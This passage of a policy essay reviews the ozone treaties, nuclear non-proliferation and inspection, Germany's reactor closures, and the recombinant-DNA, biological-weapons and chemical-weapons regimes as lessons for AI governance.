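The lasting damage depends on how much of the illegal gas is still trapped in foam. Montzka said nobody knew how much, but that a large amount could delay recovery by a few more years, according to South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*.

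Members' own reports had missed the violation for about five years, and scientists found it with instruments whose readings factory owners could not falsify. They were also lucky that the stations on Jeju and Hateruma lie downwind of eastern China. Much of South America, Africa and India has no comparable stations, and researchers never fully explained the rest of the increase. In November 2025 the parties adopted a decision on improving regional monitoring, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Ten months later the UN's weather agency warned that its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

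Some of the remaining emissions do not violate the treaty, which exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. This use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The parties discussed the exemption in 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

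### Whether the problem was easy

People who want a treaty on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol, as Columbia Climate School's *AI's Promise Requires Innovation in Governance, Not Technology Alone* does. Critics usually object that ozone was an unusually easy problem.

In one respect it clearly was. Unlike the countries in the ten-country example, the United States, the biggest consumer of CFCs, had no reason to free ride. An American government estimate from the late 1980s put the cost of the original protocol to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had been the only country to cut CFCs, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, more than 60 times the cost. It could therefore concentrate on persuading other countries.

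The industry was also small and concentrated. DuPont, the American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. No country depended on CFCs as Saudi Arabia depends on oil. DuPont could also hope to sell the replacements, so some people think the treaty succeeded only because the company already had substitutes.

DuPont looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s, when regulation seemed likely, and stopped around 1981, when the new Reagan administration made it seem unlikely. Its chemists knew of promising compounds, but these cost more than CFCs and no customer would pay extra. In 1986 the company endorsed international limits, saying that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. Its research spending then rose steeply. Even so, on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the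 evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel convened by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* tested the same question across the whole industry. It compared patents and scientific articles about possible CFC substitutes with those about similar chemicals that the treaty did not affect, and found that work on the substitutes grew strongly after 1987. Durwood Zaelke, who heads an American institute that campaigns for fast cuts in greenhouse gases, gives the likely reason in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Manufacturers knew from the binding schedules when the market for the old chemicals would shrink, which made it safer to invest in new ones.

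Many users did not need a new chemical. Electronics companies had insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113, but within a few years of the protocol they were using water or solvents made from citrus peel, or had changed the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Some saved money. The problem looks easy in hindsight partly because the treaty made companies search for alternatives, which nobody had done seriously while CFCs were cheap and legal. But regulation would not have worked so fast if there had been no workable alternatives to find, and it could not have produced the huge gap between benefits and costs.

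### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so the treaty had helped create a new climate problem. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed amending the protocol to cover HFCs, and governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

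The amendment applies most of the original design to a problem unrelated to ozone. Rich countries began to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons in 2019, and China and most developing countries were to freeze theirs in 2024. India has until 2028 to freeze its use, and must then make a first cut of 10% in 2032 and reach a total cut of 85% by 2047. Some very hot countries can claim a temporary exemption for certain air conditioners. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, and the 22 that had not included Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Algeria.

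The ban on trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined does not begin until 2033, so most of these countries joined well before it could hurt them. Some may have joined in anticipation of the ban, but low costs and business support probably mattered more. American chemical companies had patented replacements for HFCs and lobbied for the amendment. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, although it has never approved a treaty with binding limits on carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment therefore shows that the protocol's design can serve a climate goal, but in an industry much like the one it was made for.

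Full compliance with the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with having no controls on HFCs. This slightly overstates the amendment's effect, because the European Union had its own limits before 2016. Most of the gain is still to come. The projects the fund has supported so far have helped avoid emissions of about 78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or roughly 0.2% of annual global emissions from fossil fuels.

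Verification is already a problem. HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, warms the climate over 14,000 times as much per tonne as carbon dioxide. Reports from China and India implied that global emissions of the gas had fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but Stanley and colleagues (2020) found from atmospheric measurements that emissions reached a record in 2018. Neither country had yet ratified the amendment, so neither had violated it. The gap between reported and measured emissions was still among the more contentious subjects when the parties met in 2025.

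Funding is also short. During the negotiations in Kigali in November 2026, allAfrica reported that the treaty's technology panel had estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier contributions. The total for the previous three years was $965 million.

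## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Governments risked little by letting other countries count their CFC production because no army needed CFCs, but armies do want nuclear material. The machines that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and a reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, the other bomb material. Nuclear technology is therefore dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and a simple ban would have stopped the power stations too.

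### The Baruch Plan

In August 1945 the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs. Ten months later it offered to hand the technology to an international agency. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the offer to a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory. The group doubted that inspectors alone could stop a determined government, so it proposed that a UN agency own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread these plants across many countries, so that none would have a head start if the arrangement collapsed.

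Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, toughened the plan and presented it on 14 June 1946. His speech, published as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), sets out roughly this sequence:

1. An international authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
2. The authority owns or manages every activity that could lead to a bomb, and licenses and inspects the harmless ones, such as research reactors.
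3. Countries that break the rules face swift penalties, which none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto.
4. Once these controls are working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of the ones it has and shares its remaining know-how.

International ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the authority may enrich uranium, an inspector who finds anyone else doing it has found a violation, and doesn't have to work out what the uranium is for. Baruch wanted quick penalties because he thought a government that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months.

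Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed nearly the reverse order. Countries would first outlaw atomic weapons, then destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six, according to a press report of the time, the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Each government would punish offenders on its own territory, and the veto would stay. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered that thirty countries had signed a ban on gas and bacterial weapons in 1925, yet all the major states had kept researching and stockpiling them, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, another report of the time. Gromyko thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

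Unlike in the ten-country example, where everyone acts at once, one side had to go first, and it would be exposed if the process stopped halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would by then have revealed where its uranium and laboratories were, while the United States still had its bombs. That information had military value, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet programme before it produced a weapon. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs while the Soviet Union still had a large army in Europe and had let in no inspectors.

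Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both first. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have walked away after the early stages having given up very little. Baruch put most of his effort into the fight over the formal veto, which Wallace and others thought pointless because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council agreed.

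A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, and by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet position softened a little in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies under the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, and they went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the two countries'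 combined stock grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### The bargain of 1968

The next attempt required much less of the countries that already had the bomb. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons for the time being. They promised to work towards disarmament, with no deadline, and to help others acquire peaceful nuclear technology. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections. Argentina's diplomats called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* recounts.

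The treaty now has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea is the only country to have left. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, relays an explanation of why the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed: by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. Neither had to disarm first, so the order of steps no longer mattered to them.

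The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. Their basic method is bookkeeping. Each government declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check for every plant that

opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock = 0.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, so it should end the year with 110 kg. If inspectors measure 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for, and they have to judge whether that is more than normal measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares missing material with the amount from which someone could plausibly make one bomb. It sets that amount at 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 (the kind of uranium that a bomb needs).

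Bookkeeping works well at small plants but badly at very large ones. A factory that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1%, could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without the loss appearing in its books. So inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and make unannounced visits.

If they find a violation, they report it to the agency's 35-member board, which can refer the country to the Security Council. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and its permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

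### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where they found almost all the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium for years. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no reason to enter. The engineers used electromagnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that most experts thought obsolete.

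The agency had been checking accurate records that left out the weapons programme. In 1992 its board confirmed that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which governments also report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which can pick up particles of enriched uranium too small to see. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary, and a government that is hiding nuclear activities has an obvious reason not to join.

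Better detection did not solve the problem of enforcement. In 1992 the agency's laboratories analysed samples from North Korea and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to open two suspect sites, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors had caught the violation. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is true only if one counts North Korea as outside the treaty when it built its weapons, and it had made its first plutonium while it was still a party to the treaty.

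### Nine countries instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory back to Russia.

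Kennedy's warning is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty, although people often credit the treaty with the difference between his forecast and the outcome. He was describing what might happen, and gloomy forecasts were an equally poor baseline for global warming. Many of the countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one.

Statistical studies face the same difficulty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of member. Some had no interest in the bomb and lost nothing by promising not to build it. Others wanted the bomb and joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology. In the third group, a government that wanted the bomb came to power after the country had joined, and found it hard to leave without revealing its aim. The treaty restrained only the last two groups,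 but all three look the same in the data because governments that want the bomb have good reason to hide their intentions.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then comparing members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

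This is the best estimate available, but it can't fully account for hidden intentions. If governments that privately wanted the bomb also tended to stay out of the treaty, the estimate credits the treaty with a difference that already existed. CSIS notes that this bias would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. A much smaller bias could still mean that the true effect is well below sixfold. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

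Alliances are the first of at least three other explanations for why so few countries built the bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one, but the United States had promised to defend them. An alliance is not always enough, since Britain and France built their own bombs while allied to the United States. A country's doubts about the promise seem to matter most. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, soon after President Nixon withdrew about a third of the American troops stationed there.

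American pressure ended that programme. The United States threatened South Korea's financing for reactors and hinted that the alliance was at risk, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its order for a French plant to separate plutonium. Taiwan was already a member of the treaty when it secretly worked towards a bomb, and the United States twice forced it to stop. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that such threats have worked better than the record of sanctions suggests. Countries that depend on the United States usually give in or never start, so it mostly imposes sanctions on countries that depend on it less, and those sanctions often fail.

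Export controls are the third. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then agreed rules on what they would sell and on what terms. These rules slowed weapons programmes, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded them and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The treaty's promise of civilian nuclear help may also work against its main purpose. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes.

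All of these are hard to separate from the treaty. South Korea ratified it in 1975 partly because Canada would not otherwise sell it a reactor. The treaty gave exporters a standard for deciding which customers were safe, and it let American diplomats accuse Taiwan of breaking a promise instead of merely defying the United States. It probably made pressure easier to apply and more effective, but it would have achieved a good deal less without a superpower willing to apply that pressure to its friends.

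### The record in 2026

The promise to disarm has a mixed record. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, mostly because of reductions by the United States and Russia after the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but both countries said they would stay within the limits.

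New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Russia offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, and at a conference that spring Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider the offer (Flatoff and Kimball 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

The NPT's five-yearly review conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed text, the third in a row to fail. The draft contained the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the draft forward for adoption. When he asked for a smaller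 agreement on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Much as at Antalya, delegates had removed most of the text's substance before it failed. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about nearly everything else but worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, including a call for a successor to New START, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and a reference to keeping them under human control.

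Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that a failed review does not change anyone's legal obligations. Earlier reviews failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty stayed in force. Iran is a more serious test of the treaty because the dispute there is over inspection itself.

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits and unusually close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying, and Iran then gradually stopped complying. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. About 42 kg of uranium at that level contains 25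 kg of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb, so the stock was enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

The agency could state that figure because its inspectors had been measuring the stock. Iran suspended cooperation after the Israeli attacks and the American ones nine days later. By November the agency said it could no longer keep track of the material at the bombed sites. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. At the review conference, the American delegate complained that Iran was refusing the agency access and information, and Iran's delegate replied that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked one without them. The bombing damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left the agency less able to say where the uranium is. Other governments may have learned from it that opening their sites to inspectors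 does not protect them from attack.

### Germany's closed reactors

Institutions may have blocked too much civilian nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had already turned many people in Germany against nuclear power. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident and closed the last three in April 2023.

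In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and gas plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power. Their 2019 working paper estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost about $12 billion a year in total, more than 70% of it from those deaths. That values each death at around $7.6 million, so the total depends heavily on a figure economists disagree about. The 2022 published version gives a lower range of 3 to 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from deaths. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

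Nobody can name the people who died because a coal plant ran longer, so voters and politicians are likely to give more weight to a reactor accident. There are still arguments for the German decision. An average can hide a very small chance of a very large disaster, and some people would reasonably accept a worse average to avoid that chance. The study also takes the growth of renewable power as given, but opposition to nuclear power was one reason Germany subsidised so many solar panels. If that opposition made the subsidies politically possible, part of the benefit of cheap solar power should count in the decision's favour. But Germany could have subsidised solar panels and closed its coal plants before its nuclear plants.

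Nuclear power has stagnated in countries that never decided to abandon it. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% today. Supporters blame excessive safety rules, while others say reactors became too expensive to build. The timing partly supports the second explanation. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, mostly because electricity demand had slowed and interest rates had risen. They had placed those orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to much stricter rules. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion, and started up seven years late.

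The three researchers who analyzed the cost of solar modules worked with other colleagues on a similar analysis of reactors. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" expenses, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, designed to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. On recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

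Regulation and construction costs overlap as explanations. When a regulator changes a requirement halfway through construction, engineers redraw the plans while workers wait, and the delay lowers measured productivity and adds interest on loans. South Korea's experience suggests that strict rules need not have this effect. Its reported costs fell over decades of repeatedly building similar designs, although critics note that the figures come from the industry. Solar panels also had an advantage that no regulator could have given reactors, because factories make panels by the million, while a country builds a few dozen reactors at most, largely by hand and outdoors.

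Construction costs probably did more than safety rules to limit new nuclear power in the West, though nobody has measured the two effects separately with much confidence. Construction costs do not explain why the German government closed the country's reactors, since utilities had paid off most of them years earlier.

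## Genetic engineering and biological weapons

Governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning because they had built it themselves, in secret. Genetic engineering came out of university laboratories in the early 1970s, and the biologists who invented it were the first to restrict it.

### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973, biologists at a conference on nucleic acids decided to take their concerns to the public, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate. In July 1974, Berg and ten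 colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses.

Nobody had the power to enforce this pause, but Berg later said researchers everywhere had observed it. Some scientists had doubted that such caution was worthwhile. At a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety precautions would use up grants and slow the fight against cancer, so "it behooves us to accept some risk", as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts.

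The pause was meant to last until an international conference, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, most of them molecular biologists, but *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* also lists lawyers, physicians and journalists. The participants agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment, and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

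Nobody could estimate the risk. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who took part, wondering how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk". The participants expected the first estimates to be intuitive and wanted researchers to reassess them as knowledge grew, according to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary workbench, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks. They also graded bacteria from EK1 to EK3 by how poorly they survived outside the laboratory. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the new DNA in ordinary conditions. Researchers could trade one kind of protection for the other. DNA from humans or other primates,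 which might carry viruses that infect people, required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. Most DNA from frogs or fish required only P2 and EK2.

The guidelines were not law, but institutions had to follow them to receive NIH money, and companies that took none complied voluntarily, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. The NIH took away several grants from Martin Cline, a Los Angeles researcher who in 1980 tried gene therapy with recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. The European Molecular Biology Organization advised on guidelines in Europe, and Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, credit it with influence in the United States as well. Britain went further and in 1978 required laboratories by law to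 report recombinant DNA experiments.

By then the evidence was reassuring. Specialists in gut infections concluded in 1977 that researchers could not accidentally turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a germ that causes epidemics. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and the mice did not catch the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules in several steps from 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. It has since added rules, for example on synthetic DNA.

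Asilomar comes close to what Collingridge recommended, because its rules were easy to correct. It is weaker evidence that scientists can avert a disaster. Imperiale and Casadevall think the original fears were greatly overstated, though nobody could have known that in 1975. The rules may therefore have prevented little harm, and they delayed some research by a few years.

### What the organisers left out

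David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic alteration of people. The organisers were aware of such issues, since Berg had been writing to the bioethicist Leon Kass about the social consequences of genetics. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that the scientists reduced a political question to one about laboratory accidents, which they could answer themselves. Many of the scientists also feared that Congress would regulate their work if they did not regulate it themselves.

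Commerce was also missing. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique for copying genes in bacteria. Herbert Boyer, one of the technique's two inventors, helped to found Genentech in 1976, and two years later Genentech's scientists had bacteria making human insulin. No federal rule bound such companies, but in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for it.

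In the organisers' defence, they had less than four days, and a conference that also tried to settle weapons, patents and human heredity might have agreed on nothing. But leaving out weapons had a drawback that few people in the room could have known about. Several Soviet biologists attended Asilomar, and two years earlier their government had set up a secret weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

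### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members, now 188, may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The ban covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Berman (2026) points out in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that this includes engineered ones.

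The convention has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues count three full-time staff in its support unit, who mostly help with paperwork. Members have agreed since 1987 to report yearly on their laboratories, vaccine factories and disease outbreaks, but nobody checks the reports. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

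The Soviet Union had refused inspections, and the United States, which had given up its biological weapons in 1969, did not think such weapons valuable enough to insist on them. Biology is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can keep track of plutonium by measuring how much there is, because a bomb needs several kilograms of it. But a single bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can have nearly 17 million descendants in eight hours, so an inspector learns little by weighing the stock. The same tanks can also be used to grow germs for weapons or vaccines.

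The Soviet programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. It produced enormous quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

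Members of the convention began to study inspections in 1991 and spent the second half of the decade negotiating a protocol. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the draft would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The American government also feared that inspectors would expose drug companies' secrets. The talks collapsed, and members have not agreed on a protocol since.

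Mahley was probably right that a determined government could have hidden a laboratory from these inspectors. But inspections can still turn up evidence of a weapons programme. UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 war noticed that the country had imported tonnes more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons. No treaty would have given inspectors the powers they had in Iraq. Even so, a programme as large as the Soviet one would have been much harder to run with foreign inspectors visiting its factories.

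Governments set up a new working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, possibly with legally binding measures. Berman's April 2026 article describes a draft, not yet final at the time, that recommends national rules against the misuse of synthetic biology and AI. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. His statement reversed the American position of 2001, at least in words.

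Imperiale and Casadevall see the convention more favourably. They credit it with keeping people safe, noting that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the convention's 50 years. The convention has surely made such weapons more shameful to own. But germs spread slowly and unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own troops, so armies had reasons not to use them even without a treaty. The Soviet Union was violating the convention the whole time, and it didn't use its weapons either.

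### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has most of the verification measures that the biological one lacks. Its 193 members declare their weapons and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another at as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's 41-member council can stop the inspection. Chemical companies helped design the inspections to protect trade secrets. Concern about trade secrets also helped to defeat the biological protocol.

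By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, under inspection. The United States finished last, 11 years after the final deadline. It and Russia had already wanted to get rid of these ageing weapons, but inspections let each confirm that the other was destroying its stockpile too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked less well against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy, but it went on using sarin and chlorine. In April 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, but Russia blocked the Security Council from punishing it. After President Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let the inspectors in, and they suspected that more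 than 100 undeclared sites may have been involved in the programme.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. Six months later someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Wasil and colleagues report that the OPCW called the evidence on both sides "insufficiently substantiated" at that point and opened no formal investigation. By then Russia had lost an election for its seat on the OPCW's council. No member had ever demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because a government would look foolish if the inspection found nothing and would have to act if it found something.

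So inspections made a large difference to what countries did with weapons they had admitted to having. They did much less about hidden weapons, as in Iraq's nuclear programme, and nothing to overcome a veto. They still did far more than the biological convention could, since nobody knows how much of the Soviet stock Russia destroyed.

### Gene-edited children

In 2012 researchers showed how to edit DNA cheaply with a tool called CRISPR. A person whose DNA was edited as an embryo passes the edit on to their children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Like the Berg letter, this was a request from scientists to other scientists.

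He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, ignored it. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The medical case was poor, because doctors already had safe ways to keep the father's HIV from the children. The edits also did not match the natural mutation that gives resistance. He had kept the work from the public, and a court later found that he had forged the ethical approval. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning. Some tried to talk him out of it, but none alerted the authorities in time.

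Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court also confirmed that a third edited child had been born. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The professional norm failed to prevent the births, but it may have discouraged imitators, and it gave the Chinese government a standard to put into law.

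Investors are now testing that standard. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could prevent inherited disease, and said it would not proceed unless the method proved safe. In May of that year, three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on edited pregnancies. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such pregnancies, through a clause it must renew with each budget.

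### Bacteria in a mirror

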